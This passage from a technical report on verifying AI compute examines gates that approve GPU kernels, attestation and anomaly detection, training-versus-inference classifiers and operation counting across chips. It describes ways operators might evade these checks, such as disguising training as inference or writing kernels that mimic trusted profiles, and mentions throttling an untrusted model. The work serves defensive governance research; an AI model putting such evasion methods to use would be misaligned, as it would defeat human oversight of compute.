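An approver could divide the work in the same way. Along with each approved hash, it could send the gate a short test of the kernel's arguments, such as a maximum matrix size or a rule about which memory the kernel may overwrite. The test would use numbers that the gate can read from the launch command. It could not check the contents of the accelerator's memory, so it would not reveal whose model or data a permitted address holds.

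### Confirming that the approved kernel runs

An approved kernel can still go wrong after the gate admits it. Other code on the chip might alter it, or a flaw in the kernel might let unusual input divert its execution.

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, describe a way to confirm a kernel's code inside the accelerator without relying on any secret that the manufacturer has built into the chip. It uses timing:

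1. A trusted program on the host sends the GPU a checking program and a set of random numbers.
2. The checking program uses the numbers to compute a checksum of its own code, keeping every part of the GPU busy as it does so.
3. The host program compares the answer with its own calculation and measures how long the GPU took. A modified checking program would give a wrong answer or a late one.
4. The checking program, now trusted, computes a SHA-256 hash of the user's kernel in GPU memory, combined with a new random number. If the hash is right, it starts the kernel directly, so nothing else can run in between.

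On an NVIDIA A100, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. They then added one no-op instruction to the program's 428-instruction main loop. The loop repeats 100,000 times, so the delay accumulated, and even the shortest modified run exceeded the limit, at 0.4966 seconds. About one in 200 runs of the unmodified program would also exceed the limit, in which case the host program repeats the test.

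The margin is narrow, and it applies to a version without one of the intended defences. In the full design, the program rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs, to prevent an altered program from computing the checksum of a clean copy. With that feature, the program reached only 75% of the GPU's peak speed, leaving spare capacity for extra instructions to run without causing a delay. Ivanov and colleagues restored full speed with additional work, but the host then needed 8 to 39 minutes, depending on its processor, to calculate the expected answer. They believe manufacturers could solve the problem by adding an instruction that clears the GPU's instruction cache.

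SAGE also assumes that the verifier knows the exact hardware, including its clock speed, and that the GPU driver is trustworthy. If the developer's driver can't be trusted, the gate would have to run its own. SAGE is too slow for routine launches. Repeating it before every launch in the Llama-3.2-3B test described earlier would take about two hours. A gate might instead use it after a reset, as an additional check on the chip's own attestation report.

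#### Comparing a run with a trusted profile

*ShadowScope*, by Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), looks for unusual behaviour while a kernel runs. It uses the GPU's performance counters, which record measurements such as the number of instructions executed and the amount of memory read. The system records these readings over time while trusted kernels run, then compares each new run with the recording. Small marker kernels before and after each kernel separate its readings from those of its neighbours, and the system raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

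They tested the method on two NVIDIA GPUs against four known kinds of attack:

| Attack | Average detection rate | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overrunning a buffer to divert execution | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping or disabling part of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Disturbing memory cells by rapid repeated access | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing other programs by blocking memory | 100% | 4% |

Short kernels were the hardest to check. One sorting program produced fewer than 20 readings per kernel, and its false-alarm rate was 25%. Even a 4% rate would mean 400 false alarms in 10,000 program runs, so stopping the chip at each alarm would be impractical. An alarm could instead prompt a closer inspection.

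Almusaddar and colleagues also designed a hardware version, ShadowScope+, which takes readings more often and has a checking unit inside the GPU. It slowed programs by 4.6% on average and added about 0.03% to the chip's area. Those figures come from a simulation of the GTX 480, a much older and smaller GPU than today's AI accelerators.

The hardware version would suit governance better because NVIDIA's software for reading the counters can observe a kernel only from within the same program, which the user controls. In either version, an approver would need trusted recordings for each kernel and its usual input sizes. The tests used known attacks and did not include a kernel written to match another kernel's profile, which a determined user might try.

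#### Following the path through the code

The two WarpGuard systems check a kernel's control flow, the order in which its instructions run. Both address flaws in which a kernel writes past the end of a buffer and overwrites a stored address. Execution then continues in the wrong place, although the code and its hash have not changed.

Lindenmeier and colleagues' system records the execution path and sends it to a verifier, which compares it with a map of permitted paths. Recording every thread would produce far too much data, but NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 that normally follow the same path, so one record can cover the whole group. When the researchers reproduced a published attack on a small NVIDIA Jetson computer, the verifier detected the forbidden step.

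Eight neural networks ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when the system recorded only function calls, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it recorded every block of instructions. Much of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, and the researchers suggest using dedicated tracing hardware instead. A diverted kernel might also alter the records while they are in GPU memory, before the verifier receives them. The system does not cover kernels generated at run time, because it needs the map beforehand.

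Santos-Grueiro's system adds instructions that run just before each protected return or jump. They compare the destination with those allowed at that point and halt the kernel if it isn't one of them. The system made 52.2 million of these checks in the tests and blocked the attacks on the places it protected. It could not determine the allowed destinations for 15 groups of jumps or calls, which it reports as unprotected. A strict gate could refuse any kernel that contains jumps or calls reported this way.

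Programs that ran for at least 50 milliseconds took roughly nine to ten times as long with this protection. Most of the slowdown again came from the tool that inserts the checks, while the main parts of the checking each added less than 1.3%. Santos-Grueiro therefore tried writing the checks into the compiled files before loading them. This worked for 374 places in 17 of 59 files, all for one generation of GPU.

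Both systems assume that the kernel's author is honest and that the attacker is an outsider who exploits a mistake. In governance, the author may be the party under suspicion, and a kernel can do something forbidden while following its intended path. The approver would therefore still have to examine the code, even with control-flow checks in place. Adding these checks to a compiled file also changes its hash, so the approver would have to list or sign the modified file.

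## What does approving each kernel guarantee about the whole workload?

An allowlist controls which code runs, but few of the rules that states might want to verify are about code. In typical examples from Baker and colleagues, a developer might have to train a model with fewer than a set number of operations, or test a frontier model for its potential to help people obtain weapons of mass destruction before deploying it widely. Nobody could check either rule by examining one kernel. Even examining a whole chip may reveal little, because each accelerator in a distributed job may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications, as Petrie and Aarne point out.

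AI software builds very different computations from the same few kernels, so a list of approved kernels broad enough for one useful workload usually permits many others. Most importantly, a list for running a model also permits training one.

### One layer, run and trained

A linear layer, the commonest component of a neural network, multiplies its input X by a matrix of learned numbers W, the weights. The example below uses matrices with two rows and two columns, written with a semicolon between the rows:

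X = [1 2; 0 1] and W = [1 0; 1 2].

Running the layer takes one multiplication, Y = XW, which gives [3 4; 1 2]. Suppose the right answer is T = [2 4; 1 3]. Training adjusts the weights to bring Y closer to T. A superscript T, as in Wᵀ, means the matrix's rows and columns are swapped.

| Step | Formula | Result | Type of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Y = XW | [3 4; 1 2] | Multiplication |
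| Error in the output | dY = Y − T | [1 0; 0 −1] | Scaled addition |
| Gradient for the layer before | dX = dY·Wᵀ | [1 1; 0 −2] | Multiplication |
| Gradient for the weights | dW = Xᵀ·dY | [1 0; 2 −1] | Multiplication |
| New weights | W − 0.1·dW | [0.9 0; 0.8 2.1] | Scaled addition |

With the new weights, the layer's output is [2.5 4.2; 0.8 2.1], and the sum of squared errors falls from 2 to 1.14. Training consists mostly of repeating these steps many times, over many layers and examples.

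Inference already needs both types of operation, because language models routinely add a layer's output to its input. An allowlist that permits multiplication and scaled addition for inference therefore permits every row of the table. Training uses the same kind of arithmetic as inference but about three times as much per example, because the two gradients take twice as many multiplications as the forward pass.

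Standard training software uses some specialised kernels, for instance to update the weights. Leaving those off the approved list would stop that software from training and would probably make any substitute slower. This would discourage casual violations but would not rule out deliberate ones.

### Kernels that take their instructions from data

The example assumes that each kernel does one job. Since 2025, engineers have been writing megakernels that do many jobs, in an order the kernel reads from memory. Conventional software launches a separate kernel for each operation, which leaves much of the chip idle between launches. To save time, a megakernel stays on the chip and carries out the whole series.

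Hazy Research (2025), a group at Stanford, described an early version in March 2025. The kernel receives a table of instructions at run time, and changing the table can greatly change what the kernel does. Two months later, in *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) merged the roughly one hundred kernels in a forward pass of Llama-3.2-1B into a single "megakernel". Each of the GPU's processing units runs an interpreter that executes a list of instructions prepared by a Python program. The interpreter supports seven types of instruction. On an H100, the megakernel was more than 1.5 times as fast as existing systems.

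The technique has spread since then. Hazy Research's *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025) applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model running on several GPUs. *MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a compiler that automatically turns an ordinary PyTorch model into a megakernel. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes a complete system for serving users. Each entry in the system's task list is a row of 32 integers. The first integer selects one of sixteen operations, and the others give details such as the layer and the block of output to compute.

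The hash of such a kernel identifies the interpreter but not the program it will run. That program crosses the host link as data, so a gate that checked only code would let it through. Part of the program may never cross the link. In Cohere's engine, for example, the chip creates some of its own task queue after computing which parts of the model each token will use.

This matters more when the instructions are more general. Cohere's sixteen operations cover only text generation, and an approver could examine each one. But if an interpreter could multiply any two matrices and store the result anywhere, one approved hash would cover both the inference and the training in the example above.

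The remedy is to treat the task list as code. Cohere's rows are only 128 bytes each, in a fixed format. Spector and colleagues reuse a list for hundreds of forward passes, so a gate might need to check each list only once. *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) already analyses a megakernel's schedule before running it and rejects invalid schedules. It does this to prevent errors that would make the GPU hang, so an approver's version would also need rules about permitted operations and memory. If the chip creates tasks itself, the approver would have to examine the code that creates them.

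Megakernels are unlikely to replace ordinary kernels. *One Megakernel is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the best number of megakernels ranges from zero to four, depending on the model and how many requests it handles together. A gate would have to deal with both megakernels and ordinary kernels.

### Rules on arguments and order

In the linear-layer example, training, unlike inference, changes W. A gate could use this difference by hashing the weights as they load, marking their memory as read-only and refusing any launch that would write there. Honeycomb already enforces similar rules for regions of memory.

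Protecting W is not enough, because the new weights could be written elsewhere in memory and later launches could use them from there. The gate must also require one of the two matrices in every multiplication to come from the protected region. This rule would block the calculation of dW, since neither Xᵀ nor dY is in that region. But it would also block attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, because attention multiplies two matrices that the model has just computed. The approver could make an exception for a specialised attention kernel, as many systems already combine the steps of attention into one kernel. Somebody would then have to establish that this kernel was too specialised to calculate dW.

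The approver also has to decide who may load new weights. Accepting only weights with approved hashes gives the strongest guarantee, but an operator would need permission for every model and every small set of add-on weights that adapts a model to a task. A looser policy could accept any weights but limit how often they change.

Capping the matrix size in each launch would increase the number of launches without limiting the total computation. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices is exactly equivalent to eight multiplications of 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, plus some additions.

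A rule could instead fix the order of the launches, as a signed recording does, and require each launch to use the previous one's results. Petrie and Aarne consider a fixed description workable for a set number of inference steps with a dense language model, which uses all of its parts for every token, but not for mixture-of-experts models, where the data determine which parts are used. Cohere's model has 128 experts and uses eight of them for each token, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations in one layer. No approver could list them all, so the rule would have to be general, such as "any eight of these 128, with their weights in protected memory".

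### Declaring the whole computation

In a more general approach, the developer describes the computation and the guarantee processor checks the description. Petrie and Aarne propose a compute graph, a record of each operation and the data it used and produced. For the example above, the graph would show that X and dY produced dW, that dW changed W, and that a later forward pass used the updated W. That pattern indicates training, whatever the individual kernels look like.

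The developer could declare the graph before the work starts or declare each operation as it happens. An advance declaration lets the guarantee processor refuse a forbidden workload before it begins, but it cannot describe choices that depend on the data. Petrie and Aarne recommend that ambitious research focus on declaring operations as they happen. This method also avoids some of the limits on program analysis that follow from Rice's theorem, because the log contains only the path the program took, not every path it could have taken.

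If the gate trusted the accelerator, it could use the kernels it admitted to determine which operations ran. Otherwise, the guarantee processor could recompute a random sample of the results. If 1% of the entries in a matrix product are wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen entries are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the check would detect the problem about 95% of the time. Each entry in the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 8,191 additions and multiplications, so checking 300 entries takes about 2.5 million operations, less than 0.002% of the original work.

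Sampling takes little compute, but the developer can't reuse the memory that holds the inputs until the check ends. The check also has to tolerate small rounding differences, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They would have a verifier rerun some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. This recomputation can confirm that the declared work took place, but it can't rule out other work.

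The weak point is unaccounted-for time, because workloads vary so much in how efficiently they use a chip. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured GPU utilisation of 58.9% for Llama-3.2-1B but only 15.5% for the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, whose GPU spent most of its time waiting for the host. If an operator declared only the OLMoE work, a verifier would have to decide whether the chip had really been idle for the other 84.5% of the time. A gate that recorded every launch would help, as long as no other route into the chip existed. For clusters, it is still an open problem to verify from the data that chips exchange, including their kernels, that the cluster ran only the workload its operator claimed. Baker and colleagues list this among the main research challenges.

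#### How large would the log be?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might process 10 kernels a second, each described in 1 KB. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then add 1 GB to the log every second. Measured launch rates are much higher:

| Case | Launches per second | Log per accelerator | Log for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne's estimate | 10 | 10 KB/s | 1 GB/s |
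| Llama-3.2-1B, separate launches | About 45,000 | 45 MB/s | 4.5 TB/s |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, separate launches | About 19,000 | 19 MB/s | 1.9 TB/s |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with CUDA Graphs | About 85 | 85 KB/s | 8.5 GB/s |

The Llama figure follows from Vellaisamy and colleagues' measurements and the Qwen figures from *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, all on an H100. Both sets of measurements cover text generation for a single request, which uses many short kernels. Training uses longer kernels, but ten a second would still be very few, since each would have to run for a tenth of a second. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 0.14 milliseconds at 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly an H100's top speed for 16-bit numbers.

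Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to store months of logs locally. The storage it needs depends on the logging rate: ninety days of logs would take up 78 GB at their rate, but 350 TB at the rate for Llama.

Workloads launch the same kernels repeatedly, which makes it possible to shorten the log. The Llama test used 77 kernel names in 8,475 launches, so a log could describe each kernel once and afterwards record only a reference and the arguments. CUDA Graphs could shorten the log further by replacing hundreds of launches with one, provided that the gate has recorded the graph's contents. A megakernel needs only about one launch per token, but a log of its launches would be useless without the task lists.

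Petrie and Aarne conclude that, even at their lower rate, the log of a very large cluster would be too big for one device. Each group of chips would have to analyse its own part of the graph and pass on a summary, perhaps each time the developer saved a copy of the weights. At the measured rates, much smaller clusters would also need such summaries. Someone would also have to write the software that recognises forbidden patterns. They allow four person-years for basic checks, such as counting operations, and ten or more to explore sophisticated ones.

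### Counting operations across chips

Some rules can be checked with only a total count of operations. Suppose an agreement limits any one model to 10²⁶ operations. An H100 that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 8,000 years to reach the limit, while 100,000 of them would take a month. Because the work can be split across so many chips, the count has to move with the data from chip to chip.

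A gate could calculate most of its own chip's count from launch arguments. Multiplying a matrix with *m* rows and *k* columns by one with *k* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*mkn* operations. For kernels whose loops depend on the data, it could use the chip's performance counters or assume the worst case. To combine the counts, Petrie and Aarne propose the following method:

1. Each accelerator restarts with its memory cleared. Its interlock chooses a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero.
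2. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock first sends its log. The log lists every session that could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
3. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are new to it. Where both logs contain the same session, it keeps the higher count.
4. The total for a result is the sum of the counts in the log that accompanies it.

The separate entries prevent double counting. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back, the log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. If each chip kept only one running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

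A log covering a million sources is about 30 MB. That is small next to the gigabytes chips exchange in training, but sending it through an 800-gigabit-per-second network card would take about 0.3 milliseconds. This delay would affect short, frequent messages most. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise groups of counts. Sending only the changed entries would also help.

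Data from outside the cluster need separate treatment because they could contain the results of earlier, uncounted work. An auditor could inspect a dataset and sign its hash, or the system could accept only data whose hash had been on record for some time. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a three-month delay and a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run would make a project of 10²⁷ operations take at least 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely if the log recorded the total.

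This method depends on an interlock on the connections between accelerators, because a gate on the host link alone would miss that traffic. It counts all the work that could have influenced a result, so it tends to overstate the total, but it leaves out work that a chip discards without sending, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. Within those limits, a count can enforce a rule about scale without anyone deciding whether the work was training. Baker and colleagues stress that it is a separate question whether the threshold is a good measure of danger.

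### Recognising training from outside

A verifier could look for patterns that usually accompany training instead of following every operation. Petrie and Aarne suggest using data such as power use, memory use and the traffic between chips, perhaps with a language model on secure hardware reviewing the kernel logs. A classifier that uses this data will flag some permitted workloads and miss some forbidden ones. An operator who knows how it works can adjust a forbidden workload until it passes. To discourage this, the verifier could keep old records and re-examine them whenever the classifier improves.

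The best test so far measures electrical current. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) describes an experiment with a probe clamped around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. A digitiser sampled the probe's output ten million times a second in five-second recordings. Because the probe belongs to the verifier, the operator cannot falsify its readings in software, as it might with the chip's own reports.

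They made 930 recordings of undisguised work. 17 openly available language models, each running inference and three forms of training, produced 680 of them, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip, produced the other 250. Their classifier first sorts recordings into AI and non-AI work, then sorts the AI work into training and inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were new to it. Training was recognisable mainly from the weight update, which draws less power than the other steps because it depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

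Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 more recordings in which they used four methods to disguise training as inference. The table shows how often the classifier still recognised training. The ranges are 95% intervals across the 17 models.

| Version of the classifier | Three easier disguises | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on undisguised work | 74–100% | 30–74% |
| Also trained on the other three disguises | 99–100% | 48–88% |
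| As above, with an extra rule for weight updates | 99–100% | 98–100% |

The disguises reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%, so they would slow a violation even when they hid it. Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with an earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari, which used the chip's own slower telemetry. That study's classifier averaged 98.2% across twenty types of disguise but scored only 42.6% on the hardest one.

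These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought that classifying work by power use would probably be difficult if a determined state tried to evade it. But the extra rule was a response to the hardest of the four disguises, so its success against that disguise is only weak evidence that it would work against a new one. The experiment also used only one chip. Across 100,000 chips, a 3% error rate would produce about 3,000 wrong answers in every five-second round. This kind of classifier is more useful for choosing which machines to inspect than for stopping work automatically.

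### Limits that need no judgement of purpose

A rule can also limit what a group of chips can do and let their owner choose the work. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on communication. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another, but their connection to everything else is fast enough only for text, not for the gradients that chips exchange in distributed training.

Gradients take far more bandwidth than text. The gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, come to 140 GB. One exchange would take almost four hours through a connection limited to 10 MB a second, while the same connection could carry more than two million tokens of text every second. The 128 chips could still train something by themselves, but at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in a year, one-sixtieth of the 10²⁶ limit. Scher and Thiergart think existing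 technology would need only minor changes and that inspectors would not need to read any code. They warn that new methods of distributed training, which need less communication, could make the bandwidth limit less effective.

Another possibility is to slow the chip itself. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes four controls on a GPU's on-chip memory. They are meant for slowing an AI model that its operators no longer trust. Some other system, such as an authority that sends a signed command, would decide whether to slow it.

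The controls were tested on a simulated NVIDIA A100 performing inference, in which the model first processes the prompt all at once, then generates its answer one token at a time. Reducing the chip's main shared cache to one-eighth of its normal capacity cut the speed of the first stage by up to 80% but hardly affected the second. Increasing the cache's response time eightfold slowed only the second stage, again by 80%. The controls would need fewer than about 10,000 additional one-bit storage elements, and performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

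Training, like prompt processing, multiplies large matrices, so a smaller cache would probably slow training too. The control therefore could not slow training without also harming people who send long prompts. An operator with five times as many chips could offset an 80% slowdown, so throttling would work best alongside a limit on how many chips can work together.

### What each policy could enforce

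For each kind of rule, the table gives the least demanding policy that could enforce it, assuming that the gate covers all routes into the chip and that the accelerator correctly executes what it receives.

| Property | Weakest policy that could enforce it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code identity | An allowlist of hashes or signatures, checked at loading | Must include task lists for kernels that read their instructions from data |
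| Memory isolation | Static validation, with a check of the arguments at each launch | Needs control of the memory map |
| Total operations | A count on each chip, shared whenever chips exchange data | Needs interlocks between chips and a rule for outside data |
| Training versus inference | Read-only weights, with a rule that multiplications must use them | Needs an exception for attention; operators who also train need a declared compute graph instead |
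| Model identity | Approved hashes of the weights, read-only memory and the same rule on multiplications | Every new or adapted model needs approval |
| Purpose | None that examines only kernels and their arguments | The same model and kernels can serve a harmless or a harmful request, so someone must judge the requests and answers |

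## How would compilers and drivers have to change?

Much AI software compiles its kernels while the program is running, so they can't be approved in advance. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, works this way. *State of torch.compile for training (August 2025)* (ezyang, 2025) explains that this just-in-time compiler compiles a function only when the program first calls it, and pauses the program while it does so. Nobody outside the developer's machine has seen the resulting machine code. A gate that admitted only signed kernels would therefore stop such a program almost at once, even if all its work was permitted.

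### From Python to machine code

Take a layer that multiplies two matrices, adds a bias and applies an activation function (a simple formula applied to each number separately). Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, describe most of the steps:

1. A component called Dynamo runs the Python code once on real input and records the operations in a graph. It also records guards, the conditions under which the graph stays valid, such as the sizes of the matrices.
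2. For training, another component derives the graph of the backward pass.
3. Inductor, the code generator, merges operations where it can. Here it might leave the multiplication to a library and turn the bias and activation into one kernel, written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels.
4. Triton compiles that kernel to machine code. On NVIDIA's chips it goes through PTX, a portable code that isn't tied to one GPU model. Triton stores the result under a key made from the argument types, the values fixed at compile time and the launch options.
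5. The driver loads the machine code into the accelerator's memory, and the program launches it.

On later calls, PyTorch checks the guards and reuses the stored code if they hold. If none of its stored versions fits, it starts again from step 1. Only the machine code crosses the host link, so a gate there would not receive the Python, graph or Triton source that an approver might have read. Somebody therefore has to vouch that the machine code came from the approved text.

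### Where new binaries come from

Changing tensor shapes are one cause of recompilation. According to ezyang, torch.compile first compiles code with every size fixed. When a size changes, it recompiles and tries to produce a version that accepts any size, which doesn't always work. Meta's engineers call this recompilation a significant source of overhead on the PyTorch blog.

Autotuning produces far more. A Triton kernel has adjustable settings, such as the size of the block of data that each group of threads handles, and the usual way to find the fastest combination is to try them. *tritonBLAS* (2025) explains that on the first call with a new key, Triton compiles every candidate and times it on the GPU. *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* (2025) reports up to 1,000 candidates per tensor shape for flash attention, a widely used attention kernel. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention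 Kernel* (2025) cites a case in which thorough tuning took nearly 24 hours for each type of GPU, and adds that a kernel tuned for 32 tokens may need tuning again for 33.

The tuner has to run each candidate kernel to time it, so the gate has to admit the losing candidates too. If a model has 70 kernels and the tuner tries 200 settings for each, 14,000 binaries cross the link and only 70 are kept. Timings also vary slightly between runs, so two machines compiling the same source may choose different kernels with different hashes.

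Some developers ship kernels as PTX so that they will work on later chips, and NVIDIA's driver compiles the PTX into machine code on the host when the program loads. A new driver may translate the same PTX differently, and if an approver had signed only the PTX, the gate would block the translation. The simplest remedy is to switch this translation off, which NVIDIA already allows, and ship machine code for each approved chip. A new version of the Triton compiler could also change most of the hashes on an allowlist at once.

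People also keep writing new kernels, and AI models now write them too. Slides on *Helion* (2026), a higher-level kernel language from the PyTorch project, mention thousands of custom kernels in use at large companies. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models that write Triton kernels. These models were competitive with frontier models whether their kernels were compared with uncompiled PyTorch or with torch.compile's output, although every model generally produced fewer kernels that reached a given speedup over the compiled code. AI can also shorten the tuning. In PyTorch's *From Minutes to Seconds*, a language model proposed settings for Helion kernels, and the resulting kernels ran as fast as those from the standard search after about a tenth as many trials. That would reduce the number of binaries per kernel from hundreds to tens, which is still too many to review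 by hand.

### Compile times and reuse

PyTorch's *The Challenge of PyTorch 2.0 Compilation* reports that one of Meta's largest recommendation models took 1,826 seconds to compile, including 844 spent waiting for kernels to compile and 238 spent timing the candidates. Some models can take an hour or more. Over a year, Meta's engineers cut the time for one large model from about 3,000 seconds to under 500, partly by trimming candidates and reusing earlier results. An older plan, PyTorch's *How To Bring Compile Time Down to Zero*, estimated that storing the output of the later stages could save over 90% of the time on repeat runs. In a talk listed by DevConf.US (2026), a Red Hat engineer describes matching new cases to stored settings more loosely, which cut tuning for matrix multiplication from 1,238 seconds to 92.

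Reuse helps an approver as well, because a stored binary needs only one approval. But Meta's engineers found that one optimisation gave the same work different cache keys on different runs, and they had to name sizes consistently before the stored results were of much use. An allowlist needs stricter consistency, because a cache miss only delays a job, while an unexpected hash at the gate stops it.

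One option is to forbid generated kernels and use only signed libraries. In *Deep Learning Compilers*, Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026) tested five small workloads with and without torch.compile on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. A chain of element-by-element operations ran 8.21 times as fast when compiled, and a normalisation block 4.43 times. Two workloads dominated by matrix multiplication and attention gained 1% or nothing, because they already relied on well-tuned library kernels. A ban would therefore slow the heaviest parts of a language model only a little, but it would slow the small operations between them considerably. These were synthetic inference tests on an old version of PyTorch, so the slowdown for a whole training run is uncertain.

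### Six ways to approve generated code

#### Compile ahead of time and sign the bundle

PyTorch's developers are already moving this way, for reasons of their own. In a distributed training job, each process normally compiles the model separately, and all must do it identically. PyTorch (2026) describes an alternative in which one process compiles the model beforehand and every machine loads the result, with "guaranteed no compile" during training. So far it is a preview that supports Llama 3. An approver could sign the resulting file if it contained machine code for the exact chip. torch.compile also has a setting that turns any unexpected recompilation into an error, which a developer could use to find kernels missing from a bundle before a gate blocked them.

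Tuning can happen beforehand too, and the Helion project recommends this for production. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* describes tuning an attention kernel for vLLM, a popular system for serving language models, and reducing the findings to a short rule that picks one of two values for each of two block sizes. The rule allows at most four combinations, while a full search might try hundreds. On an H100, the rule still cut the kernel's delay by a factor of up to 9.8 for short prompts.

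A bundle works less well for input shapes that nobody foresaw. Suppose it covers sequences of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and a batch of 3,000-token sequences arrives. The job can pad each sequence to 4,096 tokens, but most layers then do 37% more work. Attention does up to 86% more, because its work grows with the square of the length. With a version for every multiple of 256 tokens, padding would add only 2.4% to the work in most layers, but the bundle would need sixteen versions of each kernel that depends on the length.

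#### Sign templates

A template is one compiled kernel that takes the sizes as arguments. *DLCB* (Collins, Brandon and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler built at NVIDIA that produces such kernels. The compiler treats each size as an unknown and collects the equations that the operations impose. For instance, multiplying two matrices requires the first to have as many columns as the second has rows. Sizes that the equations determine become constants in the code, and the rest become arguments. Before each launch, a small program on the host checks the equations that the compiler couldn't settle and calculates the arguments. Because the user controls the host, a gate would have to run this program instead, which it could do because the program uses only sixteen types of instruction.

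On an H100 running image models, kernels with flexible sizes were about 16% slower than kernels with fixed sizes, running at 0.92 rather than 1.10 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch. Language models might slow down less, because one of the three causes Collins and colleagues identify concerns the memory layout of images. Their compiler also uses NVIDIA's cuBLAS library for matrix multiplications, and the approver would have to sign that library's kernels separately.

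#### Trust an attested compiler

The compiler could instead run in an isolated environment that attests to the compiler's hash and signs everything it produces. The gate would admit any code with a valid signature. Just-in-time compilation would continue much as it does now, and so would tuning, because the compiler could sign every candidate.

Such a signature doesn't show that the workload is allowed, since a sound compiler translates a forbidden program as faithfully as a permitted one. The environment would have to apply the approver's rules before compiling anything. The captured graph is a better place to apply them than machine code, because its operations still have names and their connections are visible. But the compiler's signing key becomes a target, since a thief could use it to approve anything. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in processors'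 isolated environments that can be exploited without physical access. Short-lived keys would limit the damage, as would keeping the compiling machines where the developer can't physically reach them.

#### Compile behind the gate

StableHLO is a standard set of operations for machine learning models, such as matrix multiplication and addition. Google's machine learning framework, JAX, can produce it, as can PyTorch with an add-on, and Google's XLA compiler accepts it. A user could send a model to the gate in this form and let the gate compile it, much as HETEE's controller runs the whole driver. Nobody would then have to approve new hashes after a change in shapes, tuning or compiler version, and the gate could time candidate kernels on the accelerator it guards.

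The gate would need to be a substantial computer, because Meta's half-hour compilation ran in parallel processes on a server, and a small secure processor would take much longer. StableHLO also does not describe hand-written kernels. A model can call one by name, but the approver would still have to approve the code itself.

#### Validate the machine code

Honeycomb analyses each kernel as it loads, so the compiler does not have to be trusted, and the analysis takes little time compared with most compilation. The main work is stating limits on each kernel's arguments. A matrix-multiplication kernel needs about 30, which Mai and colleagues generated with a script. A just-in-time compiler would have to produce these limits along with the code. Mai and colleagues found it harder to make PyTorch use the validated kernels, and eventually changed the runtime library beneath it.

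Honeycomb establishes only that a kernel is memory-safe, so an approver would need to add rules on the kernel's arguments or a count of its operations. It analyses AMD's machine code, and a version for NVIDIA may be harder to build because NVIDIA does not fully document its own. Santos-Grueiro's system analyses NVIDIA code when it is loaded, including code generated just in time, but malicious kernels are outside its scope.

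#### Offer only a restricted framework

Petrie and Aarne also suggest making the hardware available only through a framework with a limited set of functions. The framework could leave out functions that a forbidden workload needs, or require developers to declare a model's dimensions before starting, which would make a limit on model size easy to check. They note that adapting PyTorch might be easier than building a new framework, but PyTorch was not designed as a security barrier. The framework would also have to run on the gate or in an attested environment, or users could bypass it and call the driver directly.

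The table compares what each design asks an approver to trust with what it would be like to debug a new kernel.

| Design | What joins the trusted code | Debugging a new kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Signed bundle | The tools and people that build and check the bundle | Every edit, even an added print statement, needs a new signature |
| Signed templates | As above, plus the program that checks sizes | The same for edits, though new sizes work at once |
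| Attested compiler | The compiler, its isolated environment and the rules on graphs | Close to present practice, but only with approved compiler versions and no hand-written machine code |
| Compiling behind the gate | The compiler, inside the gate | Changes to the model are easy; a hand-written kernel needs separate approval |
| Validation at load | The validator | Ordinary tools work, but the researcher must rewrite some harmless kernels or add checks to them |
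| Restricted framework | The framework and its libraries | The researcher has to ask the framework's maintainers to add the kernel |

Petrie and Aarne do not want their system to impede debugging significantly. As a rough guess, they would tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. By that standard, a signed bundle is acceptable for a service that runs the same few models all day, and templates may be acceptable for training if the system has high-level support. Neither suits a researcher who recompiles a kernel fifty times in an afternoon. That work might run on a small pool of accelerators that accept unsigned code. Slow connections of the kind Scher and Thiergart propose would keep the pool out of large training runs.

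### A new sequence length

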